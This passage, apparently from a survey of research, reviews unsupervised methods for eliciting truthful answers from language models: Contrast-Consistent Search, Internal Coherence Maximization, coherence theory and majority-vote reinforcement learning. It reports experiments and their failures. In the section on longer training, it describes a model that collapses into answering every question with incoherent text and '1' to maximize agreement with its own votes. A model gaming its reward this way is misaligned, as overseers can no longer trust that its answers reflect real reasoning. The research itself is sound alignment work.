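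A few labels are enough to rule out unrelated features. A feature like the extra word "banana", which is independent of the truth and splits the questions evenly, has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching ten correct labels. But human opinion could match all ten if the questions are easy, so these labels don't solve the problem that makes superhuman models hard to supervise, which is telling the truth apart from what humans believe.

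In Mallen and colleagues' experiments, CCS recovered 54% of the gap between Bob's mistakes and the truth on the hard questions in Bob's prompts, while the best supervised probe recovered 75%. Both had trained on the same easy questions. CCS recovered only 15% when it trained on all the prompts, including Bob's. Much of its performance therefore depended on restricting the training data to easy prompts with truthful answers, which is itself a form of supervision.

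More logical constraints might narrow the choice of features, for example by requiring the probabilities of several related statements to be consistent. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to rule out features such as whether a prompt contains the word "banana" or "shed", but not the beliefs of simulated people. A political group's opinions can be as consistent as the truth, and representing them helps a model predict internet text. Collin Burns had argued that only a few features would look like truth, so people could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there would be so few.

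### The missing sign

Even if CCS finds the truth direction, the loss doesn't determine which end of it is true. Reversing every answer, so that p becomes 1 − p, leaves the symmetric loss unchanged. This is a special case of the second theorem, in which g is the opposite of the probe's own answers. A probe that is right about every question therefore fits the unlabeled data as well as one that is wrong about every question, and choosing between them takes one bit of information from outside the loss.

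Burns and colleagues scored each probe on the test questions with both signs (its answers as given and reversed) and kept the higher accuracy, which a supervisor without answers couldn't do. This also inflates the scores of weak probes, since no score can fall below 50%. On 400 test questions, a probe that guesses at random would average about 52% under this method. According to Mallen and colleagues, Roger's *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023) reported that some probes with random weights reach high scores only because someone chooses their sign. Mallen and colleagues set the sign with labeled easy questions instead.

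Burns and colleagues also proposed a way to find the sign without labels. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement. The side where the probe puts this combined statement is therefore the false side. The missing bit comes from the meaning of "and", because swapping true and false would turn "and" into "or". The method assumes that the model evaluates such combinations correctly. It also can't show that the direction represents truth, since Alice's opinions could obey the same rule.

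The simplest way to get the bit that sets the probe's sign is to test the probe on a question with a known answer. One question is enough for a perfect probe. A probe with 71% accuracy, the average for CCS, would get the wrong sign from a single randomly chosen question 29% of the time. A majority vote over eleven such questions reduces that risk to about 7%.

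## Letting a model label data by its own coherence

Contrast-Consistent Search uses a logical rule to look for truth in a model's activations, but many other features satisfy the same rule. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025), keeps a rule of this kind and adds a stronger requirement, that the model can predict each label from all the others. ICM works with written labels instead. A pretrained model labels a dataset, then either trains on the labels or uses them as examples in its prompt.

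### Scoring a set of labels

Each input becomes a claim that the model must label "True" or "False". To score a set of labeled examples, D, ICM hides one label, shows the model all the other examples with their labels, and records the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. It repeats this for every example and adds up the logarithms:

P(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labeled examples).

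Wen and colleagues call this sum mutual predictability. It is high when the labels follow a single pattern that the model recognizes, but "everything is True" is also a pattern. ICM therefore counts contradictions as well. Two different answers to a math problem can't both be right, and "A is better than B" can't be true together with "B is better than A". If I(D) is the number of contradictions, the full score is

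U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D),

where α is usually 50.

The paper illustrates the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

These claims can be labeled in 16 ways, four of which avoid contradictions. The table shows scores for three of those four and for the labeling that marks every claim true. The probabilities are invented for illustration. The score counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order.

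| Labels for claims 1–4 | Probability of each label given the other three | 50 × P(D) | I(D) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.95 | −10.3 | 0 | −10.3 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.60 | −102.2 | 0 | −102.2 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.40 | −183.3 | 0 | −183.3 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.97 | −6.1 | 4 | −10.1 |

Logical consistency alone can't distinguish the first three rows. The second row reverses every answer in the first, and the first is more predictable only because the model knows what "harmless" means. ICM doesn't have the missing-sign problem of CCS because the model already knows what "True" and "False" mean.

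With these numbers, the last row scores slightly higher than the correct labeling. A contradictory pair lowers the score by 2 points. When α is 50, a fall of only 0.04 in mutual predictability has the same effect, so the penalty is weak. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing the score still left many contradictions, and they made the search repair them directly.

### Adding one label at a time

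Trying every labeling is impossible for a realistic dataset, so ICM builds one gradually. It starts with eight randomly labeled examples. At each step it picks an example, which may already have a label, and uses the model to find the most probable label given the other labeled examples. If the new label contradicts an existing one, ICM compares the consistent ways of labeling the pair and keeps the one with the best score. Later steps can therefore correct early mistakes.

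ICM then compares the score before and after the change. It always accepts an improvement. If the score falls by d, it accepts the change with probability exp(−d/T), where T is a temperature that falls as the search goes on:

T = max(0.01, 10 / (1 + 0.99 log n)) at step n.

A 5-point drop has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first step, 6% at step 100 and 2% at step 1,000. Accepting some drops, a technique borrowed from simulated annealing, lets the search escape a poor start before it settles. The search took two to four steps per label on average.

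The number of labels the search starts with matters. With no examples, the model doesn't understand the task and guesses almost at random. When the whole dataset was labeled at the start, either randomly or with the model's unaided guesses, the search often got stuck. Eight starting labels are few enough for the search to correct. In a test with Llama 3.1 8B on TruthfulQA, accuracy fell only moderately when all the starting labels were wrong.

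### Results against human and ground-truth labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on four tasks: checking solutions to school math problems (GSM8K), judging answers to TruthfulQA questions, choosing the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot responses (Alpaca), and guessing which of two blog posts a man had written. The table gives test accuracy in percent for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K and Llama 3.1 70B on the other tasks.

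| Task | ICM labels | Ground truth or human labels | GPT-4o labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 78.1 (ground truth) | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 92.0 (ground truth) | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | 68.0 | 65.5 (one person per example) | 65.2 | 53.0 |
| Author's gender | 79.7 | 80.5 (ground truth) | 77.0 | Not tested |

On Alpaca, the test answers were majority votes of four people, so ICM predicted the majority better than a model trained on individual people's labels did.

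The blog task comes closest to supervising a superhuman model, because the bloggers had stated their gender, so the right answers don't depend on human judgment. Five annotators were right about 60% of the time on test pairs, and their labels for the training examples were only 53.8% accurate. A model trained on ICM's labels reached about 80% accuracy.

To test whether the model would have done as well with any labels of equal accuracy, Wen and colleagues flipped correct labels at random until they were as inaccurate as ICM's. These labels worked substantially worse in the prompt. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels better fit the model's own concept of the task. ICM's mistakes are probably ones the model would have made anyway, whereas random mistakes make the concept less clear.

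They also trained a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The pretrained model labeled 5,000 pairs of responses by which was more "helpful, harmless, and honest", and they used the labels to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant with a reward model based on production-grade human labels. When a Claude 4 Opus reward model graded both assistants, they scored about the same on average. The ICM assistant did better on chat and safety and worse on math and coding. Because the grader was a reward model, the comparison doesn't show that people would rate the assistants equally.

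Chat examples can run to thousands of words, so the researchers could not show the model hundreds at once and used a variant based on fine-tuning instead. The model first labels everything, and the researchers split the data into parts. For each part, they train a copy of the model on the other parts and have it relabel that part. They then merge the labels, train on them and repeat. This is self-training with the safeguard that no copy relabels examples it has just trained on.

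ICM did less well when the reward models were compared directly. Training with ICM on 5,000 unlabeled pairs beat training on 512 human labels, but with Claude 4 Sonnet it did worse on average than training on 5,000 human labels. On two hard sets of test pairs, most reward models were near chance, while the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. For a task that people can still judge, buying more human labels may work better than ICM.

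Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied ICM to moral judgments with four open models in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate on a collection of everyday moral judgments, matching or beating models fine-tuned on human labels. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 65% to 86% on commonsense morality but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian comparisons of how pleasant two situations are. The correct answers in these datasets are crowdworkers' judgments, so the result can't show whether ICM would label correctly where people are wrong.

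### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM should fail. They imagined a user who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems, only one of which mentioned it. The only instruction was to judge which poem was better. With Llama 3.1 70B, ICM did no better than random guessing.

Nothing in the prompt connects "better" with the sun, so the preference can't be the most predictable pattern. If the model has a conventional idea of what makes a poem good, that idea can produce predictable and consistent labels. A supervisor who looked only at ICM's score would have no reason to suspect a problem, and would need some labeled pairs to discover it. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, an earlier summary of the work, Wen, Ankner and colleagues therefore acknowledge that people must still supply a task description or a written set of principles.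 In the later paper, Wen and colleagues add that people must check whether the model interprets those principles as intended.

### How much comes from simpler steps

ICM combines several components, and some of them take much less compute than the search. In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested the components separately on the same datasets in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*.

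The simplest method puts a few examples with random labels in the prompt, half of them "True" and half "False". The examples still show the model what the task is and how to answer. On Alpaca, a single randomly labeled example brought accuracy within a point of what ground-truth examples achieved. Four random examples added about 10 points on GSM8K and 13 on TruthfulQA compared with no examples. On GSM8K, accuracy leveled off at about 61%, compared with about 68% for ground-truth examples.

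The second method is self-training inside the prompt. The model labels some examples without help, then sees eight of those pseudo-labeled examples while it labels a new set, then sees up to 128 of the new ones when it answers the test questions. Its weights don't change. Shrivastava and colleagues call this bootstrapping, although it involves no larger model. They choose equal numbers of "True" and "False" labels for each prompt, so the method assumes a class balance, like the half-and-half threshold in the confidence loss. Each round helped on TruthfulQA, and GSM8K needed at least two. Alpaca gained little, since random labels already worked about as well as correct ones.

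The third method enforces consistency. Given several answers to a math problem, for example, it labels the model's most confident choice "True", along with any others that give the same number, and labels the rest "False". If the model rejects every answer, all are labeled "False". Fine-tuning on unaided guesses made consistent this way almost matched fine-tuning on ground truth for Alpaca and GSM8K, but not for TruthfulQA.

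The table shows how much of the gain from ground-truth labels the methods recovered. For prompting, the gain is the difference between using no examples and many ground-truth examples. For fine-tuning, it is the difference between the untrained model and one trained on ground truth. Each range spans the datasets.

| Method | Prompting | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Two examples with random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
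| Repeated self-labeling with enforced consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

So most of the gain on these datasets doesn't require ICM's search. Repeated self-labeling may still increase mutual predictability indirectly, because the model chooses each new label to fit the ones in its prompt.

Shrivastava and colleagues expected confident labels to help, since ICM might succeed by labeling easy questions first. From each set of 512 predictions, they kept the 64 most confident "True" labels and the 64 most confident "False" ones. This improved results on TruthfulQA after one round but made little difference on the other two datasets, and with more rounds it did little better than choosing predictions at random. On GSM8K and Alpaca, the most confident quarter of the model's unaided guesses was only slightly more accurate than the rest.

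They also found a flaw in the TruthfulQA results. Wen and colleagues' consistency rule for this dataset groups the answers to each question by their ground-truth label, then requires the same label for the whole group. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, and the proposed answers include London, Rome and Moscow. The rule groups these three because they are all wrong. A model that is confident that London is wrong then automatically gets Rome and Moscow right. Contradictory answers in the same group also make "all True" less plausible. ICM's 90.9% on TruthfulQA may therefore come partly from the ground truth. The rules for the other datasets don't use ground truth in this way.

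### Thirty thousand examples

The original experiments used between 2,000 and 2,600 training examples. GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many, so Shrivastava and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with about 30,000. Training on ground-truth labels gained about 10 percentage points. The label-free methods gained less, and in most cases nothing. Some collapsed to 50–55% accuracy, close to guessing, within one or two passes through the data.

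The fine-tuning procedure makes confirmation bias a likely cause. The model labels 512 examples, trains on them, then labels the next 512 with its updated weights, and so on. With 2,000 examples, it labels about four subsets in each pass through the data. With 30,000 examples and the same subset size, it labels about 59, so it has many more chances to repeat a mistake in later labels and train on it again.

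Freezing the labels avoided the collapse. The model labeled the whole dataset once and then trained on those fixed labels, so its mistakes could no longer affect later labels. But with the two methods that put examples in the prompt, frozen labels brought no gain from the larger dataset. With consistent unaided guesses, frozen labels did significantly worse than relabeling when the dataset was small.

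Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that 30,000 correct labels teach the model something new, while 2,000 mostly draw out what it already knows. This would explain why label-free methods, which add no new knowledge, match training on ground-truth labels only on small datasets. The team didn't test ICM itself at the larger size.

### A failed reproduction

Shrivastava and colleagues couldn't reproduce ICM's results with its published code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had finished a batch of 256 examples. On the blog task, it reached about 65%, then fell to about 60%. Stopping the Alpaca search at its peak would have kept the 75% accuracy, but identifying the peak requires ground-truth labels.

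Shrivastava and colleagues report only one response from the ICM team, which confirmed that these runs had used the same hyperparameters as the ICM paper. Other researchers told Shrivastava and colleagues of similar problems. Fabien Roger is an author of both papers, so the group that reported the failure included someone who had worked on the method.

Other evidence supports the method. Wen and colleagues were initially skeptical of their own results, so they repeated the experiment with the labels removed from the data file, and one of them replicated it on the pretrained Claude 3.5 Haiku with separate code. Alizadeh and colleagues report that ICM worked on all four of their models. The method may depend on details of the code or data that nobody has yet identified.

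One such detail, a space at the end of the prompts in ICM's published code, affects the baselines. Llama models usually treat a space as the beginning of the next word, so text that ends with a space makes them likely to continue with a number. Given "The capital of France is" with a space at the end, the model continued with a distance in kilometers. Removing the space improved accuracy slightly without examples and more with random examples. On the blog task, Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% accuracy without examples, compared with about 65% in the original paper, though they aren't sure that the prompt format explains the whole difference. With many ground-truth examples, they measured about 78%, which left only about 3 points for any method to recover.

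ICM also takes a lot of compute, because checking each new label means recomputing the probability of every label so far. The number of model runs therefore grows with the square of the number of examples. A batch of 256 needs at least about 33,000 runs, which took hours on four high-end processors with Llama 3.1 70B. Repeated self-labeling handled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes.

### Why coherent answers might be more accurate

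*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why these methods work. It defines the coherence of a complete set of answers, one for each question, as the log-probability that the pretrained model gives to the first answer, plus the log-probability of the second given the first, and so on. If the order of the questions makes no difference, the total is the log of the joint probability of all the answers. The negative of this total is the number of bits needed to encode the answers using the model's predictions. Mutual predictability instead conditions each answer on all the others, not only the earlier ones.

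The most coherent set of answers can differ from the answers that are individually most likely. In the paper's example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and everyone else avoids it on both. Mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries are each more likely than mayonnaise, at 35%. But only 17.5% of people choose that combination, so mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair.

The theory treats coherence as a regularizer that penalizes answers for each bit they need. If a supervisor has N trusted labels for randomly chosen questions, then with probability 1 − δ every set of answers satisfies

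|accuracy on all questions − accuracy on the labeled ones| ≤ √((2 × bits + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / (2N)).

Suppose the model answers 1,000 questions and assigns each answer a 99% probability given the earlier ones. The whole set of answers then takes 14.5 bits to encode. At 95% confidence, the two accuracies can differ by up to 42 points with 100 labels and by up to 13 with 1,000. The guarantee is therefore weak even for very coherent answers. It needs about as many labels as questions to be useful, and there is no guarantee without labels.

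Qiu and colleagues also ask which model should measure the coherence. They prove that a certain lower bound on accuracy is highest when that model's distribution is as close as possible to the one that generated the true answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the closest one available. The proof requires log₂(1/δ) to be much larger than the number of bits. If it is ten times larger in the example, or 145, then with 1,000 labels the main penalty lowers the bound by √(2 × 145/1,000), or 54 percentage points. They acknowledge that maximizing a lower bound doesn't make a method the best in practice, and they have not compared coherence with other regularizers.

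ICM and repeated self-labeling use no trusted labels for the task, so neither theorem covers them directly. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that the pretrained model already encodes the examples it trained on, so maximizing coherence alone has much the same effect as fitting those examples with the regularizer added. They therefore describe the overall method as "semi-supervised", with the supervision coming from pretraining.

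According to the conjecture, the number of unlabeled questions should be comparable to the number of relevant examples in pretraining. If a narrow topic has far more unlabeled questions than that, coherence can outweigh what the model learned from real text. This might have contributed to the collapse with 30,000 examples, although Qiu and colleagues don't discuss that experiment.

Their own experiments show similar instability. They had a 1-billion-parameter Llama model answer 100 school mathematics problems, then repeatedly replaced some of its answers with new ones written after it saw other answers. Over 40 rounds, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%, but the best round of each run averaged 45.9%. They had to generate half of the new answers from the model's original prompt to keep the process from settling on a narrow set of bad answers.

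In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 12 science questions and four emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had just lost a job. After 2,048 rounds, the model answered the science questions in an emotional style and described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation". The answers had become more alike, but they did so by taking on a shared persona. The researchers say they picked this setup because it showed the effect most clearly, and that two others gave less consistent results.

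Coherence favors the truth only if the true answers are more coherent under the pretrained model than a typical set of answers drawn from it. Qiu and colleagues expect most false systems of belief, such as conspiracy theories, to fail this test because they contradict much of what the model has read. That argument is weaker for mistakes that people make consistently, such as radiologists' tendency to miss early pneumonia, because labels that repeat the mistake also agree with one another. For this reason, Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect their simple methods to draw out superhuman knowledge. The methods also did significantly worse when the group tried them on less convenient data.

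## Majority votes as rewards in reinforcement learning

The coherence methods judge an answer by how well it fits the model's answers to other questions. A simpler check compares several of the model's answers to the same question. When a question has a short final answer, one can sample many solutions, take the most common final answer as the pseudo-label, and train the model to agree with it.

Recent work uses majority votes as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers, a rule gives each one a reward, and training makes answers with higher rewards more likely. For mathematics problems, the reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Replacing the correct answer with the majority vote among the model's answers removes the need for labeled problems. It also makes the method a form of self-training, because each round's labels come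 from the model from the previous round.

### Sixteen samples

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), where the push on each sample depends on how its reward compares with the rest of its group:

push = reward − average reward of the group.

Some versions also divide by the group's standard deviation. The table shows two invented questions with 16 samples each. The majority is right on the first question, but on the second, six samples give the same wrong answer and only four give the right one.

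| Answer | Samples | Push from the vote | Push from ground truth | Share after one round | Share after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Question 1:** right answer | 9 | +0.44 | +0.44 | 72% | 84% |
| Popular wrong answer | 4 | −0.56 | −0.56 | 16% | 9% |
| Other wrong answers | 3 | −0.56 | −0.56 | 12% | 7% |
| **Question 2:** right answer | 4 | −0.38 | +0.75 | 18% | 12% |
| Popular wrong answer | 6 | +0.63 | −0.25 | 55% | 71% |
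| Other wrong answers | 6 | −0.38 | −0.25 | 27% | 18% |

The last two columns use a formula that He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive for majority voting. If the majority answer has a share p, and training continues on the same vote until the model stops changing, the new share is

mp / (mp + 1 − p).

Here m is e^(1/β), where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the previous model. The table assumes m = 2. Real training takes only part of this step before the next vote. He and colleagues prove that if the majority answer never changes, its share approaches 100%, whether or not the answer is right.

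On question 2, the six other wrong answers still correctly got zero reward. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "lucky hit". The effect is strongest when wrong answers are scattered. If three of 16 samples agree on a wrong answer, one is right and the other 12 are all different wrong answers, then 12 of the 16 rewards are correct even though the pseudo-label is wrong. But training still makes the only correct answer less likely.

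### Training on the test questions

Zuo and colleagues' method, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), trains a model on a test's questions without using the answers. For each question, the model writes 64 solutions for the vote, and 32 serve as training examples. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after training. AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions, MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and GPQA is the graduate-level science test.

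| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned almost as well from majority votes as from the correct answers to the same questions. Training on one math test also improved its scores on the others, so the model did not just memorize its votes.

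Some of the gain probably came from better-organized answers. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model scored lower on the easiest MATH-500 problems (25.9%) than on those of middle difficulty (36.3%), so weak mathematics was not the only cause of its errors. After training, it scored 71.2% on the easiest problems, with solutions about a quarter as long as before. It gained only 17 points on the hardest problems.

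Zuo and colleagues attribute the success on AIME partly to lucky hits. At the start of training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority vote was right on only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. But a rule that gave every answer a reward of zero would already have been correct about 87% of the time, because most of the model's answers were wrong.

### Longer training

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used majority votes among 32 samples to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems, and tested it on AIME and AMC problems that were not in the training data. With 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset or 919 older AIME problems, voting matched training on the correct answers. With DAPO, a harder set of about 17,400 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final performance from training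 on correct answers, and then fell. Training on the MATH problems also collapsed after more than two passes through the data.

During the collapse, the model's agreement with its own votes jumped toward 100%. After 1,200 steps, it answered every question with a string of incoherent text followed by the final answer "1". This maximizes the reward, because a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with the majority.

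He et al. found the same rise and fall with Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO. They tuned the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of samples and the penalty for moving away from the original model. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline, and the most stable one they found collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

In runs of 600 steps, training always collapsed with 512 or more questions but never with 32 or 128. In one test, He and colleagues trained on 32 questions for which the model's initial majority answer was almost always wrong, and accuracy on AIME and AMC still improved.

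Whether majority-vote rewards work also depends on the model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph problems. Voting produced lasting gains only for the Qwen model that had extra pretraining on mathematics. A general Qwen model improved on science for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps.

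### Why wrong votes can cancel or spread

On MATH-500, TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority vote from 66.4% to 85.2%. The vote could not have improved if training had only made each question's most common answer more common. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, attribute the improvement to questions affecting one another. All the questions in a batch change the same network weights, and at batch sizes of 64 to 128, a question's own samples caused less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. In one batch, the majority was wrong on 76 questions, but the update from the votes still pushed the model toward the right answer on 82% of them.

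Wrong votes therefore do little harm if their errors push the weights in unrelated directions. Suppose a fraction ε of B questions have wrong votes, and each error is as large as a correct push. Let ρ_e be the average alignment between the errors and ρ_g the average alignment between the correct pushes. The part of the update that points in a wrong direction, relative to the size of the correct update, is then

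√[ε × (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g)].

With ε = 0.3 and ρ_g = 0.02, if the errors are unrelated (ρ_e = 0), their part of the update is 22% as large as the correct update with 256 questions and 8% as large with 2,560. If the errors share a direction, with ρ_e = 0.045, these figures are 47% and 45%. The alignments are close to values that Wilson and colleagues measured.

Wilson and colleagues confirmed the difference by corrupting correct rewards. Flipping up to 30% of them at random left the direction of the update unchanged, but flipping the same share by a common rule, which targeted the longest correct and shortest incorrect solutions, ruined it. Errors in the majority votes were about as unrelated to one another as random rewards. They caution that these results describe single updates, and that a model trained on correct answers throughout still finished ahead.

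Even a small shared tendency can grow over many updates. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) models N questions with two possible answers each. The preference on each question depends partly on that question's own parameter and partly on one that all questions share, such as a bias toward a particular answer. Each question gets only 1/N of the training, so its own preference sharpens more slowly as N grows. Training on any question updates the shared parameter, so that parameter's growth rate doesn't depend on N. With more questions, the shared bias has longer to grow before the individual preferences settle.

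With three samples per question, the average push toward an answer that the model gives with probability p is

F(p) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

It peaks at about 0.096, when p is about 0.79. In Ding's simulations, collapse began when

λ² × N × ln(0.096 / F(p))

exceeded about 2.6, where λ is the strength of the shared influence and p is the model's initial confidence. With λ = 0.1, chosen for illustration, a model that starts at 62% confidence collapses with about 500 questions, and one that starts at 73% needs about 4,500. A model that starts above 79% doesn't collapse at all. In a small Transformer, removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back, but the theory predicted the outcomes of individual runs poorly.

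### Rewards for confidence

Other methods reward the model's confidence in a single answer. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) rewards self-certainty, which measures how far each of the model's next-token predictions is from a uniform distribution. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) rewards low entropy, which is entropy minimization done through reinforcement learning. The paper reports consistent improvements for Qwen, Mistral and Llama models.

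Later comparisons were less favorable. He et al. tested voting and four confidence rewards, and all five eventually failed, in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole solution made solutions too short, because each added token lowers that probability. If every token has a probability of 90%, a 20-token solution has a probability of 12% and a 40-token solution 1.5%. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Performance declined most slowly with voting and self-certainty. In Rahman et al.'s experiments, however, training with self-certainty collapsed in every setting.

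*When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) also found that every label-free reward it tested eventually led to collapse. With early stopping, the best of these rewards beat training on correct answers for two Qwen3 models, but Llama 3.1 8B collapsed immediately under all of them.

Wilson and colleagues' analysis suggests one reason is that a confidence reward favors the same kind of solution on every question, so its errors share a direction. In their measurements, the update from self-certainty was noticeably further from the correct one than the update from voting.

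### Classical remedies for confirmation bias

Image classification researchers met the same problem earlier. In 2019, Arazo and colleagues showed that a network trained on its own pseudo-labels overfits the wrong ones. They reduced the problem by blending pairs of images and their labels, and by including a minimum number of examples with true labels in every batch. FixMatch, a method from 2020, discards pseudo-labels below a confidence threshold, typically 95%. Mean Teacher, from 2017, takes its targets from a model whose weights are a slowly changing average of the student's past weights.

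The closest equivalent of a confidence threshold is to train only on questions where most samples agree. Shafayat and colleagues kept the third of the DAPO questions on which samples agreed most, a selection that requires no ground truth. The model did about as well as one trained on correct answers to all of DAPO. It didn't collapse in three passes through this subset, but the researchers say it still could with longer training. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer as a positive label only when agreement meets a strict standard, and otherwise uses negative labels to rule out some answers.

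Shafayat and colleagues also tried a fixed teacher, computing the original model's majority votes once and using them throughout training. Training was much more stable than with updated votes, as it was with frozen labels in label-free fine-tuning, and accuracy was similar. They did not report testing a slowly changing teacher, which would fall between the two.

Shafayat and colleagues also used a small set of true labels to decide when to stop training. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on different test sets, so holding out 1% of DAPO, about 170 labeled problems, was enough to find a good stopping point. They left mixing true labels into the training to future work.

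Before reinforcement learning, Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on detailed solutions to 43,500 mathematics problems, keeping only solutions whose final answers matched trusted ones. The model could then improve with majority votes as rewards. Fine-tuning on the same problems without the intermediate reasoning didn't have this effect. Extra pretraining on mathematical text increased the gains but couldn't replace the detailed solutions.

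Another remedy resembles the class balance of classical semi-supervised learning. Ding added a bonus for giving varied answers across a batch, so a model that answers "1" to everything misses the bonus. This stopped the small Transformer from settling on a single answer, but a different shared pattern developed and accuracy still fell.

*Dual Consensus* (2026) compares the votes from two stages to catch popular wrong answers, but acknowledges that the comparison can reinforce a mistake when both stages share a bias.

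### Why mathematics suits voting

Mathematics problems have short answers that a program can compare, and many possible wrong answers. AIME answers, for example, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time and its mistakes are spread evenly over 20 other answers. In 16 samples, the right answer appears about five times on average and each wrong one less than once, so the right answer usually wins the vote. On a yes/no question, a model with the same accuracy gives the wrong answer about 11 times out of 16, and the wrong answer wins the majority vote about 95% of the time.

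TTRL brought the smallest gains on GPQA. This could be because each question has only four options, which makes wrong answers more likely to match one another, but the model's weaker knowledge of science could also explain the result.

For some tasks, an outside check can replace the vote. A program can run code against tests, and *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a tool to check answers so that a popular wrong answer doesn't keep gaining votes. He et al. expect such rewards to scale better than votes, because a proof checker doesn't become less reliable when the model changes.

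Open-ended questions have neither advantage. Two good essays on the same topic have no final answers that a program could compare. Some methods group responses by meaning and reward the ones in large groups, but the reward then favors whichever view the model expresses most often.

When the majority answer is a common misconception, the model's errors are also likely to be related across questions. A model that learned from radiologists who miss early pneumonia might call an affected patient's X-ray healthy in 13 of 16 samples. A strict agreement threshold would keep that label, and a fixed teacher would repeat it. Other X-rays of early pneumonia would push the model toward the same mistake, so a larger batch wouldn't cancel it. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail in such cases.

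## Stress tests with misleading, unbalanced and unanswerable data

Shrivastava and colleagues found that simple label-free methods nearly matched training on ground truth, but they warned that their benchmarks had roughly balanced training sets, no common feature more salient than the truth, and an objective answer to every question. In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues, an overlapping team, published tests that each remove one of these conditions, all of which semi-supervised learning usually assumes.

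| Test | Assumption it breaks |
|---|---|
| Data with a feature more salient than truth | The clearest division in the data is the one the supervisor wants |
| Training sets with few or no examples of one class | The learner knows the class balance |
| Political opinions mixed with math problems | Every input has a right answer, so confident predictions are better than undecided ones |

### Models, methods and ceilings

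Each method starts with a pretrained Llama 3.1 model that has not been trained to follow instructions. The method can use unlabeled examples of the hard task, labeled examples of a much easier task, or both, but not information about which misleading features the hard data contain, how the labels are distributed, or which questions have an answer. Canavan and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter model for the math problems with misleading features or unbalanced data, the 70-billion-parameter model for the unanswerable questions, and both for detecting malicious commands.

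The model judges each statement without first writing out any reasoning. Prompting methods score a statement by the log-probability of the positive answer minus that of the negative answer. If the model gives "True" a probability of 60% and "False" 20%, the score is ln(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1. Probes instead use the model's activations for a contrast pair, as in Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), and score the statement by the difference between the two activations along the probe's direction.

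| Method | Unlabeled hard examples | Labeled easy examples |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | No | No |
| Prompting with randomly labeled examples | Yes | No |
| Self-labeled prompting (repeated self-labeling inside the prompt) | Yes | No |
| CCS or the top principal component | Yes | No |
| Easy-trained probe | No | Yes |
| Probe trained on the CCS loss plus a supervised loss | Yes | Yes |
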